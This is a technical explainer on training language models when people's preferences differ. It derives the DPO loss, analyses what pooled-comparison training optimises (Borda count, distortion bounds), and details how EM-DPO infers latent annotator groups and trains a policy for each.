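# EM-DPO, MODPO and personalised RLHF: training a language model on preferences that differ

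## The standard pipeline and the ways people's preferences can differ

In preference training, developers adjust a language model to people's judgements of its answers. This stage comes after pre-training on a large body of text and, usually, after supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many of these comparisons to estimate a reward, a number for how good an answer is, and then train the model to give answers with a high reward. The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same optimum but trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate step to estimate the reward.

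In their standard form, both procedures fit one reward for everybody, but the people who label the data often disagree. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with RLHF, reports that the researchers' own choices among four texts matched about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. The researchers understood the task in much the same way and were trying to be consistent, so part of the mismatch is presumably noise from near-ties and lapses of attention. Collecting more labels can average out that noise, but some disagreement remains because people want different things from an answer.

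Three families of methods try to handle differing preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses the EM-DPO algorithm to look for hidden groups among the people who gave feedback, then trains a model for each group and merges the results. Multi-objective DPO (MODPO), introduced in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), trains a model for a chosen trade-off between objectives. Personalised RLHF, introduced in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), gives one model the user's identity along with the prompt. All three rework the DPO loss, so it helps to follow the full derivation of that loss.

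### From comparisons to a reward

Formally, a language model is a policy, π(y|x), which gives the probability of each response y to a prompt x. Preference training starts from a reference model, π_SFT, produced by supervised fine-tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which the reference model generates pairs of responses and human labellers choose between them. Each entry in the resulting preference dataset contains the prompt x, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l (for "win" and "lose"). It does not include a score, how strongly the labeller felt, or the labeller's name. Comparisons from many people combined in this format are called pooled preferences.

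To get from choices to rewards one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone in this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, under which

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the reward function assumed to underlie the choices, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

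The formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no choice probability, so comparisons can reveal differences between rewards but never their level. The formula also uses a single r for all labellers. It allows for a labeller who occasionally picks the answer with the lower reward, but not for one who consistently prefers it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that when labellers' preferences differ in this way, one cannot in general recover even the average of their rewards from pooled comparisons.

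RLHF fits a reward model r_φ, which is a neural network, by maximum likelihood. This means minimising the average of −log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)) over the dataset. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) built its reward model by removing the final layer of the fine-tuned language model and training it to output a single number for a prompt and response.

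### The objective and its penalty

With a reward in hand, the next step is to choose the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_SFT(·|x)).

The expectation E is over prompts from the dataset and responses that the policy generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The objective also averages it over prompts. The number β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model.

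Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text like the text it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The size of the penalty's effect depends on β. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of one half each, and their rewards are 2 and 1. The best policy picks the better response 52.5% of the time at β = 10, 73% of the time at β = 1, and practically always at β = 0.1.

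Expected-reward alignment trains one policy to maximise the average of one reward function, minus this penalty. RLHF does this with reinforcement learning, typically using an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This works but needs a lot of memory. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models that must be in memory at once, compared with two for DPO.

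### The DPO loss in three steps

**The best policy has a closed form.** For any reward function r, the policy that maximises the objective is

π_r(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_SFT(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses y, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, put this π_r into the objective for a single prompt and rearrange. The objective becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when π = π_r. So the optimum is the reference model with each response scaled up or down according to its reward. Unfortunately nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because the sum runs over every possible text.

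**The reward is a log-ratio.** Take logarithms of the same equation and solve for r:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right, the implicit reward, measures how much more likely a response is under the optimal policy than under the reference model. It equals the reward apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt.

**The constant cancels.** The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both responses. Subtraction removes it. What remains is a formula for human choices with no reward model in it and no intractable sum, only policies. Substitute the policy in training, π_θ, for the optimal one, apply maximum likelihood as before, and the result is the DPO loss:

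L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_SFT(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_SFT(y_l|x)) ) ].

This is an ordinary classification loss for telling the preferred response from the rejected one. At the start of training, π_θ equals π_SFT, so all implicit rewards are zero and the loss on each pair is log 2, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of y_w and halves that of y_l, then with β = 0.1 the implicit rewards are about +0.069 and −0.069, and the loss falls to about 0.626. Each gradient step raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, with the largest weight on pairs where the rejected response currently has the higher implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate into repeating itself.

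They also compared DPO with PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found no loss of quality. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. However, DPO is equivalent to RLHF only at the optimum, which real training on finite data does not reach. Xiao and colleagues report that DPO is more sensitive to noisy labels and does worse on prompts unlike those it trained on.

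The first two steps give the best policy for any reward r, whether it is one group's reward, a weighted sum of several rewards, or a single user's reward. The cancellation links that policy to the comparisons only if the comparisons came from r, so a method for people who disagree has to determine which comparisons came from which reward.

### Groups, objectives and users

Chidambaram and colleagues suppose that each labeller belongs to one of a finite number K of latent groups. Everyone in a group has the same reward function, but the data don't record who belongs to which group. Their dataset adds to the standard format an identifier h for the labeller, which shows which comparisons came from the same person. The groups need not match any census category. The argument for inferring them is that cultural, political and geographical influences on preference are hard to list in advance. However,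 Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that an inferred latent group can predict choices well without corresponding to any stable community or social group.

Conflicts between objectives are different, because they can arise within one person. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives an example in which a prompt asks how to become a serial killer. One response is more helpful because it is complete and well organised, while the other is less harmful. An annotator who judges the two criteria separately will rank the pair in opposite orders. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes collecting separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness, and notes that the two objectives often conflict.

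Zhou and colleagues generalise this to n objectives, each with its own dataset and reward, and combine the rewards with a weight vector w, a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one. In this setup, people differ in the weights they would choose. Chidambaram and colleagues object that judgements on several dimensions cost more to collect than plain comparisons, and that somebody has to fix the objectives before collecting any judgements.

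Preferences also differ between individual users. Li and colleagues say that standard RLHF and DPO make a usually unstated assumption, which they call preference uniformity. It holds that the probability of preferring y1 to y2 is the same for every user. They think this is reasonable for factuality and safety, but less so for style. Dropping the assumption means attaching user information u to every comparison, consisting of an identifier and, optionally, some text about the person. The reward becomes r(x, y, u). One user rarely gives enough feedback to learn from, so researchers often learn from groups of similar users instead, as Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*.

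These descriptions can overlap. If every person's reward were a weighted sum of the same few qualities, such as relevance, informativeness and style, each user could be described by a vector of weights, and a latent group would be the set of people who share the same vector. In practice, the approaches differ in the information they require. EM-DPO requires a record of which comparisons came from the same labeller. MODPO requires feedback on each objective but not the labeller's identity. Personalised RLHF requires the user's identity both during training and when the model answers.

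Success on one of these problems also does not imply success on the others. Wu and Bodhwani point out that when a personalised system accurately predicts what one user prefers, this is not evidence that it represents the spread of opinion in a population.

### What "a single model" can mean

Zhou and colleagues write that varied human preferences are hard to satisfy with a single language model, while Li and colleagues serve many users from one base model. These statements are compatible because "a single language model" can mean at least three arrangements.

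- **One policy for everyone.** The model is π(y|x), and who is asking makes no difference. Two users may still receive different answers to the same prompt, since the policy can randomise, but they face the same odds. Standard RLHF and DPO produce this, and so does the merging step that Chidambaram and colleagues add after EM-DPO, which they intend for cases where the user's group is unknown.
- **One set of parameters with an extra input.** The model is π(y|x, u), or takes a weight vector in place of the user u. There is one network to store, yet it holds as many policies as there are values of the input. In personalised RLHF the input is a user embedding, a learned set of numbers that represents one person's preferences. An unknown user gets a generic embedding and, if no text about the person is available either, an answer that is not personalised.
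- **One member of a trained family.** Developers train several models and pick one at the time of use. MODPO trains a separate policy for each weight vector of interest. The aim is to approximate the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot improve on one objective without losing on another. EM-DPO, before any merging, also yields a family, with one policy per latent group.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares abandoning a single policy for everyone to replacing a single-winner election with a multi-winner election or a personalised system. Only the single-winner election forces a compromise. If two groups want incompatible answers to the same prompt, a policy that cannot tell them apart must disappoint somebody, and the developers have to choose a rule for resolving the conflict. A model with an extra input can in principle give each group its preferred answer,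 if it receives the right input.

### A worked example

A small invented case makes it possible to compare the methods by hand. One prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the population consists of two groups with these rewards:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (70% of people) | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Group 2 (30% of people) | 0 | 3 | 4 |

This example leaves out the KL penalty and allows policies to randomise, so a policy is three probabilities that sum to one. The rows can also stand for two objectives, or for two users whose identity the model receives.

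## What training on pooled preferences optimises when people disagree

Critics of standard preference training argue that average reward is the wrong thing to maximise when people disagree. They also argue that training on pooled comparisons doesn't maximise average reward. These claims are easy to confuse, but a developer can accept either without the other. One who accepts the first needs another rule for combining people's rewards, while one who accepts only the second needs better data or a better loss.

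### Average reward as an aim

In the worked example, response A has an average reward of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.0, compared with 5.8 for B and 2.6 for C. With no KL penalty, the policy with the highest average reward always answers A. Group 1 gets its favourite and group 2 gets 0, the worst reward available to it. Switching from A to B would lower the reward of each member of group 1 by three units and raise that of each member of group 2 by three, but group 1 has more than twice as many members, so the average would fall. Randomising between responses can't raise the average above that of the best response.

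In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali and colleagues defend average reward as the target when everyone must share one policy, for instance because the developers cannot tell who is asking. They do so despite the objection that a large enough gain for the majority can outweigh any loss to the minority. They start from the fact that comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant, which can differ from group to group. A well-defined rule should rank the responses the same way whichever constants one picks.

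Max-min reward fails this test. It picks the response whose lowest group reward is highest, which among A, B and C is B, with a minimum of 3. Adding 10 to all of group 2's rewards changes nobody's choices, but the rule then picks A, with a minimum of 10. The average rises by 3 for every response, so its ranking does not change. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, the only rules that pass are affine, meaning a weighted sum of the groups' rewards plus a constant. They weight each group by its size, arguing that any other weighting counts people unequally and needs a strong justification.

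The proof covers rules that score a response using only that response's rewards. The min-max regret rule that Chidambaram and colleagues use falls outside the proof because regret compares a response with the group's best one, which cancels the arbitrary constant.

Averaging also assumes that a unit of reward means the same thing for everyone. In the Bradley-Terry model, that unit is a unit of log-odds, so a person who answers erratically looks like a person with little at stake. Suppose group 2 felt the same as before but chose much more consistently, so that its fitted rewards rose fivefold to 0, 15 and 20. The averages would become 7.0 for A, 9.4 for B and 7.4 for C, making B the highest. We can't tell from comparisons whether group 2 cares more or just chooses more consistently. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker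 might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

### What a pooled fit learns

Suppose average reward is the right target after all. To see whether pooled training reaches it, start with a single pair of responses. If a share p of the comparisons favour A, and the fitted model gives A a probability q of winning, the average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = p. With enough data, then, the fitted probability is simply the vote share, and the learned reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)). Li and colleagues prove this as a lemma about the reward that standard RLHF learns. The same holds for the implicit rewards in DPO.

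Vote shares are a poor guide to how much people care. Take a second population in which 60% of people prefer A to B by 3 reward units and 40% prefer B to A by 6. The average gap is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6, so average reward favours B. The pooled probability that A wins is

0.6 × σ(3) + 0.4 × σ(−6) = 0.573.

The learned reward therefore favours A, by log(0.573/0.427), or about 0.29. More data from the same population only makes this wrong answer more precise.

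The problem arises because the logistic curve flattens out at large gaps. A member of the minority with a gap of 3 already picks B 95% of the time. Doubling the gap to 6 adds less than five percentage points to that and lowers A's overall share only from 59.1% to 57.3%. Even if the minority's gap were infinite, A would still win 57.2% of the comparisons. Close to zero the curve is nearly straight, and the problem mostly goes away. With gaps of 0.3 and 0.6 in place of 3 and 6, A's pooled share is 48.6%, and the learned reward correctly favours B. Aiyer and Shao (2026) state the general point in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* If L is the reward gap of a randomly chosen person, pooled data show whether the average of σ(L) is above one half, but this can be true when the average of L is not above zero, and vice versa.

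With three or more responses, one set of rewards usually can't reproduce all the vote shares at once. The fit has to compromise, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out how. They show that the learned reward ranks responses by Borda count, a long-established voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the alternatives. The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero for a response a gives

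Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b),

where p(a, b) is the share of people's choices that go to a over b. The right-hand side is a's Borda count, up to a constant factor, and the left-hand side rises with r(a). So the response with the larger Borda count gets the larger reward.

In the three-response example, assuming people compare every pair equally often, A beats B 68.1% of the time, A beats C 70.5% of the time and B beats C 77.6% of the time. The average win rates are 69% for A, 55% for B and 26% for C. The average rewards have the same order, so pooled training also favours A here. But the learned reward gaps are too small: about 0.43 between A and B and about 0.85 between B and C, while the true average gaps are 1.2 and 3.2. Without a KL penalty, this makes no difference. With a penalty of β = 1 and a reference model that gives the three responses equal probability, the best policy for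 the true average rewards answers A 76% of the time and C 1% of the time. The policy from the pooled fit answers A 52% of the time and C 14% of the time, because disagreement shrinks the learned gaps and the penalty then keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify a case where Borda count and average reward rank responses the same way. Each person's reward for a response can be written as the population average plus a personal deviation. The two rankings agree if the deviations are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each response, given a mild condition on that distribution. These assumptions are reasonable for random taste or carelessness, but not for a response that most people find slightly annoying and a few badly need. The paper's example is a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly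 come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so pooled training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Mentioning the grant has the higher average reward, because it bothers the majority only slightly and helps the rest a great deal.

The pooled fit does not always follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count can rank responses differently from average reward even when a majority prefers the response with the higher average in every pair. Borda count ignores how strongly people feel, but they do not treat this as purely a defect, since a system that gives extra influence to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too. They also point to a weakness known from voting theory, that people can sometimes get a better result under Borda count by misreporting their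 preferences.

Borda count also depends on which responses people compare. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses. One type assigns the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other assigns 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average, at 5. DPO ranks the second response above the first if the third makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but reverses that order if the third makes up 4%. The users' preferences are the same in both cases, and even unlimited comparisons wouldn't fix the problem.

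To find out how common this is, they estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in 19 Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 questions, changing how often each option came up could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 of these it could change the top option. In half of the sensitive cases, shifting less than 23% of the probability between options was enough (a total variation distance below 0.23). The survey options are answers such as "very likely", and the reward estimates rest on a choice model, so this is a simulated training set based on realistic preferences. The results still suggest that the numerical examples aren't rare exceptions.

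Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a test closer to real training, using comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic had collected separately. They trained one reward model on each set and one on the combined data, then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt above a safe one. The rate was 52.4% for the helpfulness model, 3.7% for the harmlessness model and 25.1% for the combined model. Pooling two objectives without recording which one each comparison was for therefore leaves a reward model that a jailbreak can exploit. However, the experiment doesn't show that Borda count is the cause, because it has no comparison with a model trained on the average of the two rewards, which might also have had an intermediate rate.

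Their method, distributional preference learning, estimates a distribution of possible rewards for each response instead of a single number. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution lowered the jailbreak rate to 13.4%. The same model without this pessimistic scoring had a rate of 32.1%, so the reduction came from the scoring. Helpfulness accuracy was 66.2% with pessimistic scoring, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary combined model.

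### What anonymous comparisons leave out

A different loss can't recover average reward from the same pooled data either. In the 60/40 population, A gets 57.3% of the votes, and it gets the same share in a population where everyone prefers A by 0.29 in reward. Average reward is higher for B in the first population and for A in the second, but a dataset with one anonymous comparison per person looks the same in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved an impossibility result of this kind for people who always choose the response with the higher reward, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of noisy choice.

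The two populations differ in how consistently each person judges the same pair. If one person judges a pair twice, independently, both judgements favour A about 33% of the time in the uniform population (0.573 squared). In the split population the figure is 54%, because anyone who picks A once probably belongs to the 60%. Linking two comparisons by the same annotator is enough to detect the disagreement, even without knowing anything else about the annotator.

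Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to correct DPO. Standard DPO implicitly replaces the average of σ(gap) over people by σ(average gap). They add the next non-zero term of a Taylor expansion:

average of σ(gap) ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ''(m) · V,

where m is the average gap, V is the variance of the gap across people, and σ'' is the second derivative of the logistic function. Anonymous comparisons can't supply V with any of the usual estimation methods. Paired ones can. A separate model learns how often the same annotator makes two given choices, which yields the variance of people's choice probabilities, and dividing by σ'(m)² converts that approximately into a variance of reward gaps.

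As with any Taylor expansion, the approximation is accurate only when the spread is small. For gaps of 0.3 and −0.6 it gives 0.4857, against a true share of 0.4864 and an uncorrected estimate of 0.4850. For gaps of 3 and −6 it gives 1.002, which is too large to be a probability. The correction is least reliable in strongly divided populations, where pooled training is also most likely to go wrong. Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a small simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of user, where the average reward has two separate peaks and Borda count peaks between them. DPO put most of its probability between the two peaks. The corrected version favoured the peaks themselves, and did so more strongly when the researchers scaled the correction above its theoretical value.

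Collecting more answers per person can in principle work better than a correction. Aiyer and Shao ask how many times each person must judge the same pair before one can rank alternatives by average utility. They study rankings of whole models, as on the public leaderboard LM Arena, but the statistical problem is the same. Let Δ be the smallest gap in average utility between two alternatives. The obvious method, which estimates each person's gap and averages the estimates, can need on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions per person. Its estimate is biased when someone's gap is at the edge of the permitted range, and averaging over more people doesn't remove that bias.

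Their better estimators write a person's reward gap, log(p/(1 − p)), as the infinite sum of (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k over k = 1, 2, 3, …, where p is that person's probability of choosing the first alternative. With d repeated judgements, they can estimate the first d terms without bias, and the sum of the remaining terms shrinks exponentially with d. About log(1/Δ) repetitions are therefore enough, and no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. A randomised version that usually stops early needs only a constant number of repetitions on average.

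Most datasets don't contain even a few repetitions. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes were not repeats of one question. Their analysis also treats repeated answers as independent draws, but a person who sees the same two texts again may remember the earlier choice, in which case the repeat adds no information.

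### When every group labels every pair

Shirali and colleagues show that if a representative of each group judges every pair, DPO can find the policy with the highest average reward by training only on the pairs where all the representatives agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that one person prefers y1 to y2 are exp(gap), where the gap is that person's reward for y1 minus their reward for y2. The odds of everyone preferring y1 versus everyone preferring y2 are the product of the individual odds, which is exp(sum of the gaps). This sum equals the number of groups times the average gap. The loss is therefore the DPO loss on the unanimous pairs, with the difference in implicit rewards multiplied by the number of groups.

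A panel of five can represent the 60/40 population, with three members who prefer A by 3 and two who prefer B by 6. Counting preferences for B as negative, the gaps sum to −3, so unanimous panels correctly choose B over A by about 20 to 1. However, only about one panel in 9,000 is unanimous, and the judgements of all the others are discarded.

Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for a broad class of methods. With more than three groups, any loss that depends on the responses only through the policy and the reference model must ignore every pair with any disagreement if it is to be consistent, meaning that it reliably converges on the right policy given enough data. Consistency therefore conflicts with sample efficiency, which means not needing too much data. Their Taylor correction uses all the data but gives up consistency. A developer can get both by not training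 directly on the comparisons. They can fit a separate reward model for each group, average the rewards, relabel the dataset with the average and run ordinary DPO on the result. This requires one reward model per group, and somebody must know which group each annotator belongs to, because the method does not infer the groups from the comparisons.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on conversations relabelled by three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A policy trained with ordinary DPO agreed with the true average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, compared with 71.7% for one trained on unanimous panels. For separate reward models, the figures were 89.6% and 93.9%. However, they kept redrawing the simulated judgements for each pair until all three types agreed, so no pair was lost. The result supports the claim that unanimous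 labels steer training towards the true average reward, but it does not account for the cost of obtaining those labels, which would be the main obstacle with real annotators.

### How much average utility is lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) quantifies how far pooled training can fall short of the best average utility in the worst case. The paper assumes that each user's utility for every response lies between 0 and 1 and that the user prefers x to y with probability σ(γ(u(x) − u(y))), where γ measures how reliably choices follow utilities. (The paper calls this number β, but it is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty.) Rewards in the earlier sense are utilities multiplied by γ, so a user's rewards for two responses can differ by at most γ.

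The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. It is calculated with unlimited data, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means the method may deliver only half of the achievable average utility. In the 60/40 population, if each group's less preferred response counts as zero, A averages 1.8 and B averages 2.4. Pooled training picks A, so the ratio is 1.33. In the three-response example, the ratio is 1.

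Some loss is inevitable if each person provides one comparison. Gölz and colleagues construct a population with many responses, one of which is special. A small minority gives the special response a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The majority gives it 0 and everything else a tiny positive utility. They then choose the size of the minority so that every response wins exactly half of its comparisons against every other. The data now contain no clue as to which response is special, although its average utility is higher than the rest by a factor of

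(γ/2) · (1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ)).

No method can guarantee a smaller distortion than this, which is roughly γ/2 for large γ. When developers do not limit how far the policy may move from the reference model, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of the same expression and, for large γ, at least about γ. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

| γ | Smallest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO with no KL limit |
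|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When people's choices are noisy relative to their utilities, pooled training does little harm. The guarantee weakens as choices become less noisy. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in head-to-head votes. It attains the smallest possible distortion, with or without a KL limit.

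A KL limit makes RLHF's worst case much worse. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with three responses, a, b and c. Most people like c best, get a little from a and nothing from b, while a tiny minority likes only b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c. Response b does slightly better against c than a does, because the minority prefers b to c, so the fitted reward ranks b above a. That ranking wouldn't matter if the policy could produce c, but the reference model almost never does, and the KL limit keeps the policy close to the reference model. The policy therefore produces b rather than a. The distortion in such cases grows exponentially with γ.

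The construction needs comparisons drawn from a very different distribution of responses from the reference model's. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two distributions match, as they do when the reference model generates the pairs. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues address this case in a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which caps the learned rewards, and attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch between the distributions. In what Oko and colleagues call a representative regime, distortion grows like γB, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. With no mismatch, distortion is at most a constant times γ, which is the best possible rate.

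This mostly settles the dispute over the exponential bound for developers who collect fresh comparisons on their own model's outputs. Anyone who trains on an existing dataset generated by other models still faces a distribution mismatch. According to the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, RLHF under matching distributions can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. That is fair for small γ, but "best possible" is relative to what one comparison per person allows. At γ = 10, even a method with the smallest possible distortion might deliver only a fifth of the achievable average utility. All these figures are worst cases, and they depend on the zero point of utility, which cannot be inferred from comparisons.

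A good population average can hide a bad result for some groups. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) similarly distinguishes measuring the total loss from tracing it to particular participants or groups. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the guarantee to groups, provided that developers name the groups in advance and the model has access to each user's memberships. The groups may overlap, so developers can't simply train one policy for each. The algorithm keeps a distribution over responses for every group, answers each user from a weighted mixture of their groups' distributions, and updates all of those groups after each comparison. With enough data, every group gets the same distortion bound that NLHF guarantees for the population, measured against the best single policy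 for that group. If a group's members share a favourite response that the KL limit permits, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested this method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off of six groups was 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with NLHF. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, which is better than NLHF on this measure. NLHF raised average welfare across the population but lowered it for several groups. In a second test, on artificial ratings of six answers to a question, the method scored 1.07 and NLHF scored 1.36, but choosing at random did much worse, at 1.74. Neither test included RLHF or DPO, and both involved choosing from a few fixed options without training a language model. The improvement also depends on having a group label for every user, which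 pooled datasets lack.

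## EM-DPO: finding hidden groups and training a policy for each

EM-DPO estimates which hidden group each annotator belongs to from the pattern in their choices, and it trains a policy for each group at the same time. Chidambaram and colleagues released the first version of their paper in May 2024 and a revised version in October 2025.

Finding the groups and training their policies depend on each other. If developers knew the groups, they could run DPO separately on each group's comparisons. If they had a good policy for each group, they could work out an annotator's group by checking which policy best predicts that person's choices. They start with neither, so EM-DPO uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for data that come from a mixture of hidden sources. EM starts with a rough guess and alternates between the two tasks, using the latest result of each to improve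 the other.

### Inputs and assumptions

The algorithm takes a set of comparisons with an identifier for each annotator, a reference model π_SFT, and the number of groups K, which the developers choose. It returns K policies, π_1 to π_K, and the estimated probability γ_ik that each annotator i belongs to each group k.

Annotators in latent group k, or type k, make up a share η_k of the population. Given an annotator's type, their choices are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model.

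Chidambaram and colleagues assume that there are finitely many annotator types. They accept that real preferences most likely lie on a continuum, but note that psychometrics, economics and recommender systems routinely use discrete types as an approximation. They also assume that the prompts an annotator sees don't depend on the annotator's type. This holds when developers assign prompts at random, but it would probably fail for logs of ordinary conversations, where people choose what to ask and their questions may reveal something about their group.

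### The E-step: estimating who belongs to which group

Every DPO policy has an implicit reward, so it also predicts choices. Under policy k, the probability of the choice that annotator i made in comparison j is

P_k(i, j) = σ( β log(π_k(y_w|x)/π_SFT(y_w|x)) − β log(π_k(y_l|x)/π_SFT(y_l|x)) ),

where x, y_w and y_l are the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response in that comparison. The DPO loss on the pair is minus the logarithm of this number. The E-step multiplies these probabilities over all of an annotator's comparisons and applies Bayes' rule:

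γ_ik = η_k ∏_j P_k(i, j) / Σ_l η_l ∏_j P_l(i, j).

Strictly, each product should also include the probability that the annotator received those prompts, but this probability is the same for every type, so it cancels.

Suppose there are two groups with equal shares, and an annotator has made three comparisons. Policy 1 gives the observed choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, while policy 2 gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The products are 0.336 and 0.060, so

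γ = 0.336 / (0.336 + 0.060) = 0.85 for group 1,

and 0.15 for group 2. The third comparison contributes little, because both policies predict it about equally well. On its own it would give group 1 a probability of only 0.55. The shares matter too: if group 1 made up 30% of the population, the same three choices would give 0.71.

Weak evidence adds up quickly when one person labels many pairs. If policy 1 assigned each of that person's choices, on average, only 1.2 times the probability that policy 2 did, 32 comparisons would multiply the odds in favour of group 1 by about 340, and γ would be above 0.99.

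How confident the E-step becomes also depends on β. In the revised paper, the algorithm listing omits β from the formula for P, but the derivation in the appendix includes it. At the paper's setting of β = 0.1, a log-ratio difference of 2 between the responses gives a choice probability of 0.55, compared with 0.88 if β is omitted. The version with β matches the DPO loss.

### The M-step: updating the shares and the policies

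If the types were visible, the log-likelihood of the data would be a sum over annotators of log η_k plus log P_k for each of their comparisons, where k is the annotator's type. (There is also a term for the prompts, which neither the shares nor the policies affect.) Since the types are hidden, EM averages over them using the current γ:

Q = Σ_i Σ_k γ_ik log η_k + Σ_i Σ_k γ_ik Σ_j log P_k(i, j).

The M-step maximises Q. The group shares appear only in the first sum and the policies only in the second, so the shares and the policies can be optimised separately.

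For the shares, the constraint that they add up to one means that Σ_i γ_ik / η_k must be the same for every group. Each annotator's γ values also add up to one, so with n annotators the solution is

η_k = (1/n) Σ_i γ_ik.

A group's new share is therefore the annotators' average probability of belonging to it. If three annotators have probabilities of 0.85, 0.60 and 0.20 for group 1, its share becomes 0.55.

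For the policies, the second sum splits into K separate problems if the policies share no parameters. Policy k minimises

−Σ_i γ_ik Σ_j log P_k(i, j).

This is the DPO loss with all of annotator i's comparisons weighted by γ_ik. The comparisons from the annotator in the E-step example have weight 0.85 when training policy 1 and 0.15 when training policy 2. With K = 1, every weight is one and the algorithm reduces to ordinary DPO. Annotators who labelled more pairs have more influence on the policies, although every annotator counts equally in the group shares.

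Earlier methods such as MaxMin-RLHF instead use hard clustering, which puts each annotator entirely in one group. With soft weights, an annotator whose choices are ambiguous contributes to several policies until the evidence becomes clearer. As long as each M-step improves Q, a full round of EM never makes the data less likely under the model.

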